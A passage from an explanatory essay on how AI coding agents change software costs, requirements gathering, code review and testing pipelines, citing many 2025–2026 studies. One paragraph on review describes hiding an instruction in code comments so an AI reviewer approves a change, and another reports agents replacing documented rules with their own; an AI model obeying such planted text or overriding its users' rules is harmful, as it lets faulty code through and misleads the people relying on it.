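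Ordinary projects lack most of this. The shop has never had a date filter, so there is no earlier program to check the new one against, and the support staff know what "date" means but it isn't written down. Many teams also have too few tests for dozens of agents to change their code safely.

Some common work comes close, mainly moving a program to another language or library without changing what it does. Cursor's agents spent three weeks replacing the library behind the company's own interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed its early tests but still needed careful review. A company with an old COBOL system could run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, much as Carlini did with GCC. That would give agents a fixed target even if nobody remembers the rules behind the old code, but they would also copy its mistakes.

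### The price of more agents

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so an agent costs almost nothing while it waits, whereas a waiting employee is still paid. If running more copies of an agent created no extra work, fifty agents would cost the same per project as one but spend the money sooner.

But running more copies of an agent creates extra work. Each new agent has to read enough of the project to start working on it, and when several agents fix the same bug, the user pays for each fix. The Bun port used 78.6 billion tokens, and the agents wrote less than 1% of them. About 92% were repeated readings of text that the model had already processed, which are cheaper than first readings but not free.

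If all 64 of Sumner's agents had run for the full 11 days, they would have cost nearly $10 an hour each. The same calculation for Carlini's 16 agents gives nearly $4. Both figures are minimums, since some agents were probably idle part of the time. At $10 an hour, 64 agents cost about $15,000 a day and 2,000 cost about $3.4 million a week.

Cursor hasn't said what its browser cost, but Lin says the project used trillions of tokens. At the Bun port's average price per token, each trillion would cost $2.1 million. This is only a rough guide, because Cursor used different models and may have paid much less. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, names cost as one reason such systems weren't ready for business use, although prices had fallen steeply over the previous year.

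Most developers don't work this way yet. Cursor (2026) reports that 81% of its heaviest users had an agent start further agents on 29 June, compared with 15% of users in the middle of the range. Some of this gap arises because Cursor ranks users by how many tokens they use, and extra agents use a lot of tokens.

For a company with millions of users, $165,000 may be a small price for a more reliable program. A shop that can spend $1,000 a day could keep four agents running around the clock at $10 an hour. At $1 an hour it could run forty, but they would finish all the shop's listed work in a morning and then be idle until someone decided what the shop needed next.

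## Deciding what to build

Forty agents could complete every request on the shop's list in a morning only if each one specified what to build, and most don't. For example, the marketing manager might ask for a list of the shop's best customers so that she can send them vouchers.

| Customer | Orders this year | Spent | Refunded | Spent after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 12 | $600 | $0 | $600 |
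| Baker | 3 | $1,500 | $1,200 | $300 |
| Costa | 2 | $900 | $0 | $900 |

A program that counts orders puts Ahmed first, one that adds up spending puts Baker first, and one that subtracts refunds puts Costa first. All three do what she asked. She also hasn't said which period to cover, or whether to count two accounts at the same address as one customer. Ten such choices with two options each would allow 1,024 different programs.

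Some of the gaps are things she takes for granted, for example that the shop's staff don't get vouchers. Others hide a disagreement, because she wants to reward big spenders while the accountant wants to discourage returns. Only the warehouse manager knows that the shop records parcels damaged by the courier as returns, which makes Baker look like a worse customer than he is. Nobody will know whether customers like Ahmed would have kept buying without a voucher until the shop sends some out.

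### Essential and accidental difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty lies in the ideas that make up a program, such as what counts as a good customer and how refunds relate to orders. The accidental difficulty lies in expressing those ideas in a programming language and getting the program to run on a particular machine. Brooks thought the essential difficulty was much harder: "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it."

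If p is the accidental share of the effort, removing all of it speeds up the work by a factor of 1 / (1 − p), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. A tenfold gain therefore requires p to be at least 0.9. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which would keep the gain below twofold.

He also explained why earlier tools had achieved more. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing individual machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If they were right, at least 80% of the earlier effort was accidental, and later tools had less left to remove. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years, but he expected that many together could.

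The ceiling applies to tools that leave the essential work to people. Brooks counted design as essential work, but coding agents now draft designs as well as code. If half of the effort is accidental, removing it doubles productivity, but a tool that also took over half of the essential work would quadruple it. The arithmetic still holds as long as p includes all the work the AI can do.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude made the rest. These shares depend on a language model's classification of the decisions. They also give a minor choice of approach the same weight as the choice of goal,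 so Claude's share of the difficult planning could be much smaller than 30%.

### How human effort grows with the task

Liang's model, in which human effort stays proportional to the size of the task, divides the work differently, by whether the AI can predict what the person wants. For a task of E decisions, the human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here ν is the fraction of decisions that the person has to specify, each of which takes one unit of effort. The other terms are the average effort per decision spent checking the output, correcting it and dividing the task into pieces for the AI.

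Liang assumes that the decisions are independent, that each is either new to the AI or routine, and that checking means inspecting a fixed share of the output. Liang also assumes that the person knows from the start what they want and that the AI doesn't learn during the task. Under these assumptions, the effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms are zero.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are new to the AI and the person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision. A stronger agent, which makes fewer mistakes and corrects 80% of those it does make, reduces this to 0.36 units, of which 0.30 goes to specifying the new decisions. As the agent improves, saying what to build makes up a larger share of the remaining human work.

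The first and last assumptions are the most doubtful. If the marketing manager says once that refunds count against spending, she has settled the matter for every later report. Liang accepts that one general decision can settle many small ones, but expects the total to remain nearly proportional to the size of the task.

Learning would change the result more. Suppose the chance that the AI needs help with the nth decision falls as 1/n. The person would then make about 5 of the decisions in a task with 100, and 7 or 8 in a task with 1,000. Liang thinks this kind of learning is the most likely way for the model to fail, but says no current system can do it because agents don't update their underlying AI model during a task. Agents may not need such updates, because they can keep the manager's earlier answers in their notes and apply them to similar cases. Experiments are needed to find out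 how much this would help.

Liang's evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. It includes METR's first trial, where Liang attributes the slowdown to the effort of specifying and checking unfamiliar work, and a Google survey in which greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower delivery. The model predicts how the human effort needed differs between small and large tasks, and neither study measured that difference.

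People often don't know what they want. Liang gives the example of someone asking an AI to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request specifies a budget and a goal, but the person may still object if the AI proposes an app that might be illegal or is likely to collapse after six months. People discover such preferences by reacting to a proposal, and Liang argues that larger projects bring up more of them.

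### Choosing by looking

Brooks thought clients could not specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended prototypes, rough versions that perform the main functions but ignore the exceptions. Building prototypes is programming, so a fast programmer can also speed up the essential work of deciding what to build.

Suppose the marketing manager needs five rounds to get the right list of customers. In each round, the developer takes a day to build a version and the manager tries it two days later, so the work takes 15 days. Instant programming cuts this to 10 days, a speed-up of 1.5. If the AI also shows her three versions at a time and she settles on one after two rounds, the work takes 4 days, a speed-up of 3.75. Of the 11 days saved, 6 come from waiting for her less often.

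Prototypes help less with facts that don't show on the screen. The manager may approve a list without noticing that it counts damaged parcels as returns, and if customers have a month to use their vouchers, it takes a month to find out whether the vouchers worked. Comparing three lists also takes her longer than looking at one. Two practitioners writing for O'Reilly in 2026 argue from experience that AI has made it easy to start work, including useful prototypes, while product decisions and design reviews still delay releases.

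Faster programming may also reduce the number of people who have to agree. Liang extends the model to teams in which every pair of members must coordinate and faster agents produce more output for colleagues to integrate. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the team that finishes soonest shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 when agents multiply each person's output by ten. That cuts the number of pairs from 4,950 to 153. The team finishes only 1.8 times as fast, though, because coordination takes up much of the gain. Liang assumed how much time coordination takes, so the direction of the result is more credible than the numbers. A smaller development team also doesn't resolve disagreements between people outside it, such as the marketing manager and the accountant.

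### Agents that ask questions

An agent can also ask the client about missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a second AI system that knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further contact, and it passed a task only if the software passed every test.

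| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions reversed more than half of the drop in performance caused by missing requirements. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking. Li and colleagues compared the three conditions only for the two weaker models, so it isn't clear how many of Astra's failures came from unclear requirements and how many from programming errors.

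The very low scores without questions probably overstate the harm. The tests require the software to accept and return data in a particular form, and the agents had to learn part of that form from the client. A program that did the right thing but used a different form could have failed the tests, even though a human client might have been happy with it.

The simulated client was also easier to deal with than a real one. Its requirements were settled from the start and never changed, and a supervising AI checked its answers for accuracy. In the first quarter of the real conversations behind the tasks, clients revealed on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request. An agent that asks its questions early and then works alone could miss some of the other 31%.

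Questions take up the client's time too. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of such skills, penalises redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. In everyday use, Claude Code already stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

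### Agents that work it out

Some of what users leave out of their instructions is already in the code or the data. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real exchanges between people and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

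Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an online checkout where payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a function that tries the payment again. A careful developer would first check the logs and see that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that just adds the function as asked will charge those customers twice.

They built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software and 24 in research. Each task had five requirements. The first instruction covered at most two, and an agent could discover the others by reading files or running the program. With full instructions, the eight strongest models tested completed 61–83% of the tasks. With the partial instruction, the models completed 3–28% at the first attempt and 23–63% after up to four attempts, with a simulated user complaining each time about what had gone wrong.

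The drop is steep partly because a task counted as a success only if the agent met all five requirements. The models met 42–69% of the individual requirements with the partial instruction and 84–94% with the full one. The tasks also leave out more than many real instructions do. The results compare models only with one another, and a human developer would miss some of the same requirements.

Still, a more capable system would probably avoid many of the failures. In 21 of the 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent ran a check that showed the fault but didn't act on it. In 25, it replaced a documented rule with one of its own. Making the agent plan before it started work didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tried it on.

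Two other tests from June 2026 suggest that more capable models do better. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which recreates real coding sessions with a simulated user, the more capable agents needed less correction. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user revealed requirements gradually. The best models worked out most of what the user wanted, but they forgot some requirements and introduced bugs as the feedback accumulated. Better memory and more careful programming would reduce both problems.

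The user's knowledge of the subject also matters. Anthropic had Claude rate how much expertise users showed in the task. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for differences such as the kind and value of the work. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who can say exactly which rules a script must enforce may therefore need little knowledge of programming. However, Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and how often they had to be corrected, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

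### Choices that belong to someone else

A more capable agent could find the shop's staff accounts in the data and leave them out without being told. It could notice that many of Baker's refunds followed a courier's damage report, and ask the warehouse manager about them. If the agent wrote down her answer, she would only have to give it once. If she had left without anyone recording the rule, the agent might have to reconstruct it from old records, as a human developer would.

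Greater AI ability helps less when the facts needed for a decision don't exist yet. A good forecast might save the shop from trying a hopeless voucher, but the shop still has to wait for customers to respond before it can confirm that a promising one works.

The marketing manager and the accountant may disagree because they expect different effects on sales, in which case better forecasts could bring them closer together. But if one cares about customers' loyalty and the other about this year's profit, someone with authority over both has to choose. Gu and colleagues want people to keep making such decisions about what to build and how to balance difficult trade-offs, even when AI does most of the routine work.

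The owner can delegate such choices, for example by telling an agent to settle anything that costs less than $100 and is easy to reverse. The owner can sensibly delegate more to a more reliable agent, and each delegated choice removes a wait. But the owner still has to set the limit and answer for the results.

The request and design for the date filter took 5 of the 10 working days. Four of those were spent waiting for a planning meeting and one on design. An agent that could tell from the order records what "date" should mean might save the design day, but the four-day wait will remain until the product manager decides sooner or lets someone else decide.

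## Reviewing code

If forty agents write the shop's forty features in a morning, a colleague still has to review them. The date filter took him half an hour, so forty changes of that size would take 20 hours. At an hour a day, he would finish in four weeks. He could finish sooner by reading less carefully, or the shop could have another AI do some of the reading. What the shop would lose depends on what it gets from review.

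### The purposes of review

Code review is meant to find defects. A careful reviewer of the date filter might have asked why the code used the warehouse's time zone. Review also spreads knowledge, because the colleague who reads the filter learns how the order page works and can repair it when the developer is on holiday. He may notice that the shop already has a function for comparing dates and ask her to use it, which keeps the design coherent. Once he approves the change, he shares responsibility for it.

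People seem to be worse at finding serious defects than at the other parts of code review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites two studies of Microsoft. In one, most review comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about what the programmer intended. The other concluded that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

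Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) expect companies with a long-lived product to care more about "evolvability defects", which make code harder to change, than companies that deliver a project and move on. They also point out that counting defects leaves out what reviewers learn.

### How many reviewers one agent would need

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs and found that 200 lines an hour or less is an effective rate for reviewing code. At that rate, developers found more than half of the defects. These developers were reviewing their own work as part of a training method, so a colleague new to the code might need longer.

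A higher limit comes from AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco in 2005 and 2006. It recommends reading no more than 400–500 lines an hour, stopping after 60–90 minutes, and never reviewing more than 400 lines at once. The article comes from Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco used. Its figures give an average of 1,280 lines per review, so either many developers reviewed far more than the recommended amount or a few very large changes raised the average.

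If an agent writes L lines a day, and each reviewer reads v lines an hour for h hours a day, then

reviewers needed per agent = L / (v × h)

Carlini's sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, about 450 lines a day each. Sumner's 64 or so agents each translated about 4,200 lines of Bun a day. The table assumes that each reviewer can read carefully for one hour a day.

| | Lines per agent per day | Reviewers per agent at 200 lines an hour | At 500 lines an hour |
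|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 450 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Bun, translation only | 4,200 | 21 | 8.4 |

The compiler project would have needed between 14 and 36 reviewers for its sixteen agents. People whose main job was reviewing could read for four hours a day, which would cut these numbers to a quarter if their attention held up. A line-by-line translation may also be quicker to check than new code. But the estimate includes only the lines in the finished program, and reviewers would also have had to read code that the agents later replaced.

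Explanations can make code easier to read. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to the code for the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. Smart Bear examined 300 of them to see whether the notes had made reviewers less critical, and concluded that authors had instead caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. An agent can easily write such notes, but they will help in the same way only if the agent also rechecks its work. Otherwise they may make faulty code look convincing.

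### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

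In early 2025, developers active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests that month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. They didn't reach the target just by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also worked only about one more day a month.

AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. He and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI at the level of use in April 2026, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Two other methods, which compare developers who had started using AI with only those who hadn't yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with experience. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI and took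 roughly nine months to reach twice as many.

Even the lower estimates may be more than most companies could have expected at the time, though they don't limit what later models could do. The researchers call their results an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was keen on AI, set no limit on spending and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022. The estimated increase in older ones was only 12%, which could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

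The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. By the queue calculation, doubling the load on reviewers who were already busy more than half the time would have made the backlog grow without limit. The company avoided this by shifting much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

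These percentages don't show that human reviewing increased, because the total number of pull requests also grew. The next table applies them to 100 pull requests before the change and the corresponding 310 after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

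People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment doubled. Reviewers had twice as many changes to read, most of them longer, so they probably gave each one less attention than before, though some may still have read carefully before approving without a comment.

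He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo a merged change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers describe the share of pull requests that were merged as "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%.

None of these measures can show that reviewing less was harmless. A higher merge rate could mean that reviewers had become less strict. Counting reverts misses faults that developers fix in other ways or that nobody has noticed yet, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

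AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. Chen and Stratton, too, found that review took longer at companies that adopted AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. The study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, so at their company the delay probably came from waiting or slower reading rather than repeated corrections.

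### How much AI-written code nobody reviews

People seem to review a much smaller share of AI-written code in public projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviews, and 16% had reviews in which people visibly took part.

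In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with humans', people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans', so the low overall figure doesn't show that people ignore code because an AI wrote it. That figure mostly reflects the other projects, where agents were most active and people took part in reviewing only about 10% of their pull requests. Many of those projects may have only one developer.

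Duma and colleagues also count an approval without a comment as no review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, so this rule could miss many cases where someone read the code. But some of the comments people did leave weren't review. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on human authors' work.

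A later analysis, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), covered only merged pull requests. It found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human authors. Developers may have been careless with agents at first and then learned to check them. But the paper also cites a study that found the opposite trend, with reviewers commenting less and approving more over time.

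Agarwal and colleagues find that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the person who told the agent what to write counts as a reviewer or as the author. That person was the only one who examined the code in 40% of agents' pull requests, while the author was the only one who examined it in 22% of human developers' pull requests. If she alone reads her agent's code, she can find defects, but no second person learns how it works or becomes answerable for it.

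Code from the heaviest AI users gets the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it must come from a few people who submit many pull requests. Among "fleet operators", the heaviest users, the share reviewed by someone else fell below 30%. It was only about 50% for the same category in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these people probably already worked with less review.

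### Would maintainers accept the code?

Automated tests could replace some of this reading if they caught what a reviewer would object to. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows that they often don't. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a program grades each AI solution by running tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, whether they would merge five AI models' solutions to 95 of these problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

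The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this one, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its solutions. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than those from the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some rejected solutions were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

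The maintainers caught real faults the tests had missed. But they also rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so human review is a rather inconsistent standard, perhaps partly because a project's conventions change over the years.

METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human author would. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study doesn't show how maintainers would judge large changes.

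### The argument for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that companies should stop requiring a person to review every change. In his view, agents can already serve every purpose of review, more cheaply and at any hour. They can consider the whole program when looking for defects, enforce conventions, and write explanations for people who need to understand the code. He thinks the worst arrangement is to have agents write code and people check it, because reviewers can't keep up, so they approve whatever looks right.

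The company that doubled its output is good evidence that reviewers can't keep up, and its silent approvals suggest that many stop trying. Monperrus supports the claim about careless approval with a 2015 article, which is too old to show how people review AI-written code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites some more recent evidence, a January 2026 study in which agents' code was more repetitive and harder to maintain than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving it.

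Careful human review can still be useful, despite the hurried approvals. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for good reviews, and they found faults in code that had passed its tests. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites data showing that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day, as long as he reads fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes. Its author doubts that anything else a developer does finds defects as efficiently. At that pace, a person can read at most about 300 lines an hour, so he can carefully review only a small part of what a group of agents writes.

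Monperrus's evidence that AI reviewers are good enough is weaker than his evidence that people are too slow. He points out that the best agents solve over 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but automated tests decide what counts as solved, and METR found that maintainers would reject many solutions that pass them. He also cites research from 2022 and 2023 in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people on a significant share of the examples. Current models may well do better, but writing a good comment on a known problem doesn't show that a model can find every serious fault in a new change.

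Companies are already using AI reviewers while the dispute continues. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, says the tool has carried out over 60 million reviews and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent. These figures show how common AI review has become but not how many defects it finds.

### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when he notices what others miss. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a share q of the faults in a program, and a second AI reviewer misses the same share. If r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical, then

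share of faults that both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults and their misses are independent, 4% of the faults get past both. This rises to 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 20% get through.

The second reviewer could instead be a person who misses half of the faults, independently of the AI. Only 10% of faults would then get past both reviewers, compared with 12% for two AI reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. So a person can be the more useful second reviewer despite finding far fewer faults. But if the person hurries and misses 90%, 18% get through and the second AI is the better choice. Human review therefore adds more when the AI reviewers make similar mistakes and people have enough time to read the code.

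The same problem arises when an AI reviews code written by an AI. A reviewer based on the same model as the author may miss the same faults for the same reason. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for security, citing research in which GitHub Copilot often wrote code with well-known weaknesses. He recommends using models that specialise in security and, more generally, having several agents built on different models review each change. That should make shared mistakes less likely, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes if they were trained on much of the same public code.

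Two reviewing agents and the test suite missed the 19 known faults in the Bun translation. Most of the faults arose because Zig and Rust code look alike. This resemblance misled the author and may have misled the reviewing agents too, though it might also have misled a person reading quickly. Still, 19 faults is few for over half a million lines, so AI review combined with a very thorough test suite can work well for a translation.

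AI reviewers can also be deceived in ways that people can't. An attacker could use a comment or other text in the code to hide an instruction to approve the change, and the AI might follow it. Monperrus says no defence against this fully works yet. The risk matters most for open-source projects, which accept changes from strangers.

### Knowledge and responsibility

Besides finding defects, review teaches the reviewer how the code works. An agent can explain the date filter to anyone who asks, but the colleague who reviewed it already understands it. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, students who had an agent write their code did much worse on questions about it. If nobody reviews such code, there may be no one who understands it. This matters less if agents also maintain the code, unless they get stuck on a fault and a person has to take over. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some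 informal learning without review and suggests replacing it with mentoring and pair programming, in which two people write code together. Both would take up some of the time saved on review.

Responsibility is harder to hand over to an agent. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), the open-source projects that have adopted rules on AI generally allow it, but require contributors to disclose its use, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. A contributor can meet the last requirement by putting her name to code she hasn't read, which gives the project someone to blame but doesn't make the code safer.

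Monperrus would keep human approval for risky changes, new kinds of design, and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. He therefore disagrees with defenders of human inspection mainly about routine changes. If five of the shop's forty changes affect payments or customers' data and the colleague reviews only those, spending an hour on each would take five hours instead of 20 and give each change twice as much time as before.

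Someone still has to pick out the right five. In Liu and colleagues' study, one small function, requested to retry failed payments, would have charged some customers twice. Most people would consider any change involving payments risky, but not a change to a date filter, even if the accountant later used the filter to work out how much tax the shop owed.

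## Building, testing and releasing

A colleague's approval doesn't guarantee that code works, so machines also build and test each change, often several times. The company then releases it and watches for problems. A faster programmer spends less time between these steps, but the steps take as long as before.

Suppose a bug takes a developer four hours of thought and eight rounds of building and testing, at 12 minutes a round. If T is the thinking time, s the factor by which thinking gets faster, k the number of rounds and b the length of each, then

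total time = T/s + k × b

| | Thinking (minutes) | Building and testing (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 240 | 96 | 336 | |
| Developer, one-minute rounds | 240 | 8 | 248 | 1.4 |
| AI that thinks 100 times as fast | 2.4 | 96 | 98 | 3.4 |
| The same AI, half as many rounds | 2.4 | 48 | 50 | 6.7 |
| The same AI, one-minute rounds | 2.4 | 8 | 10 | 32 |

One-minute rounds save the developer 26% of her time, which may not justify rebuilding the test system, but they save the AI 89% of its time. A company that put up with slow builds for years may therefore have good reason to fix them once agents do the programming.

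More machines can also shorten the wait. Finding a bug in a million lines by repeatedly halving the code takes about 20 tests, or nearly seven hours at 20 minutes each. With seven machines, an agent can test seven points at once and narrow the search to an eighth of the code each time. The search then takes seven rounds, or two hours and 20 minutes, but uses 49 test runs instead of 20. For N lines, running m tests at once reduces the number of rounds from log₂N to log₍ₘ₊₁₎N. Halving that time would take 63 machines.

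Slow rounds can make an agent more expensive too. AI companies charge about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has recently processed, but the discount soon expires. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) estimates that an agent left waiting 5 to 10 minutes for test results has to reread about 200,000 tokens of the project at full price. With five test runs, a finished change would cost about $25 in AI and machine time, compared with $6 if small preliminary tests gave results within 30 seconds. CircleCI runs continuous integration for other companies and sells a preliminary test service of this kind. In its own data from September 2025, the median run took 2.2 minutes and the mean was 9.9, so probably only a minority of runs are slow enough to cause this problem.

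### Continuous integration with more changes

The shop can run all its tests on every change, but a large company can't. If agents double the number of changes a day and the number of tests, running every test on every change takes four times the machine time.

Large companies therefore run only the tests that a change could affect. Their build tools record which parts of the codebase use which others, so a change to the order page triggers the tests for that page and for anything that depends on it. A change to the shop's shared date functions would trigger almost all the tests. The record can miss indirect links, for example between two programs that exchange data only through a database. Running the full set of tests every few hours catches some of the faults missed this way, but by then the team may have merged dozens of changes and has to find out which one caused the fault.

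How much testing a change needs depends on how the codebase is divided. Gene Kim describes a trial of AI tools at Adidas in a foreword to *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by DORA, a Google research programme that studies how companies deliver software. Teams with loosely connected systems and quick test results increased their commits, pull requests and pace of new features by 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was closely tied to the company's central business system gained little or nothing. This is one company's account of its own trial, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

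Two changes that each pass the tests can also break the program when combined. A merge queue prevents this by putting approved changes in order and testing each one together with the changes ahead of it. If a test run takes 20 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge three changes an hour. By comparison, Cursor's browser agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak.

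Testing several changes at once saves test runs if few of them are faulty. Suppose the queue tests ten changes together and, if that run fails, tests each one separately. When 5% of changes are faulty, a batch passes 60% of the time, and the queue needs an average of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 runs per change. When 30% are faulty, only 3% of batches pass, and the queue needs 1.07 runs per change, slightly more than the one it would need without batches. Agents that submit many faulty changes can therefore use up a company's testing capacity even if the tests catch every mistake.

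Some test failures have nothing to do with the change being tested. A "flaky" test fails at random, perhaps because the network was slow or because two processes finished in an unusual order. Adding more tests can therefore make the results harder to trust. If each test fails this way once in 10,000 runs, a correct change passes a suite of 1,000 tests 90% of the time, but a suite of 10,000 only 37% of the time.

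Rerunning the failed tests solves most of the problem with little effort. But real bugs can also be intermittent. If a new bug makes a test fail one time in ten, a rerun after a failure will pass nine times in ten and let the bug through. An agent can also mistake a random failure for a real bug and rewrite code that was correct.

Generated tests can add to the problem unless something filters them. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that discards tests that don't build, don't pass reliably or add nothing. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably, and 25% increased coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Without the filter, most of the new tests would have used machine time without reaching any new code.

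### What pipeline data show

A pipeline automatically builds and tests a change and prepares it for release. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) has the largest recent data set on pipelines, covering 28.7 million runs in September 2025. The average number of daily runs was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the median rose only 4%, and the bottom quarter of teams had no measurable increase.

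Developers usually work on a branch, a separate line of changes, before merging it into the main branch, which holds the shared codebase. CircleCI compared the growth in runs on these separate branches with the growth in runs on the main branch.

| Position in the ranking by daily runs | Growth on separate branches | Growth on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 15% | −7% |
| 90th percentile | 49% | 1% |
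| 95th percentile | 85% | 26% |

CircleCI concludes that most teams write more code but ship less of it. Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery but does the CircleCI 2026 Report really show* that the company counted pipeline runs, not releases or finished features. A team that merges twice as much code in half as many pull requests would appear to have slowed down. CircleCI also didn't compare teams that used AI with teams that didn't, so other causes could explain part of the pattern.

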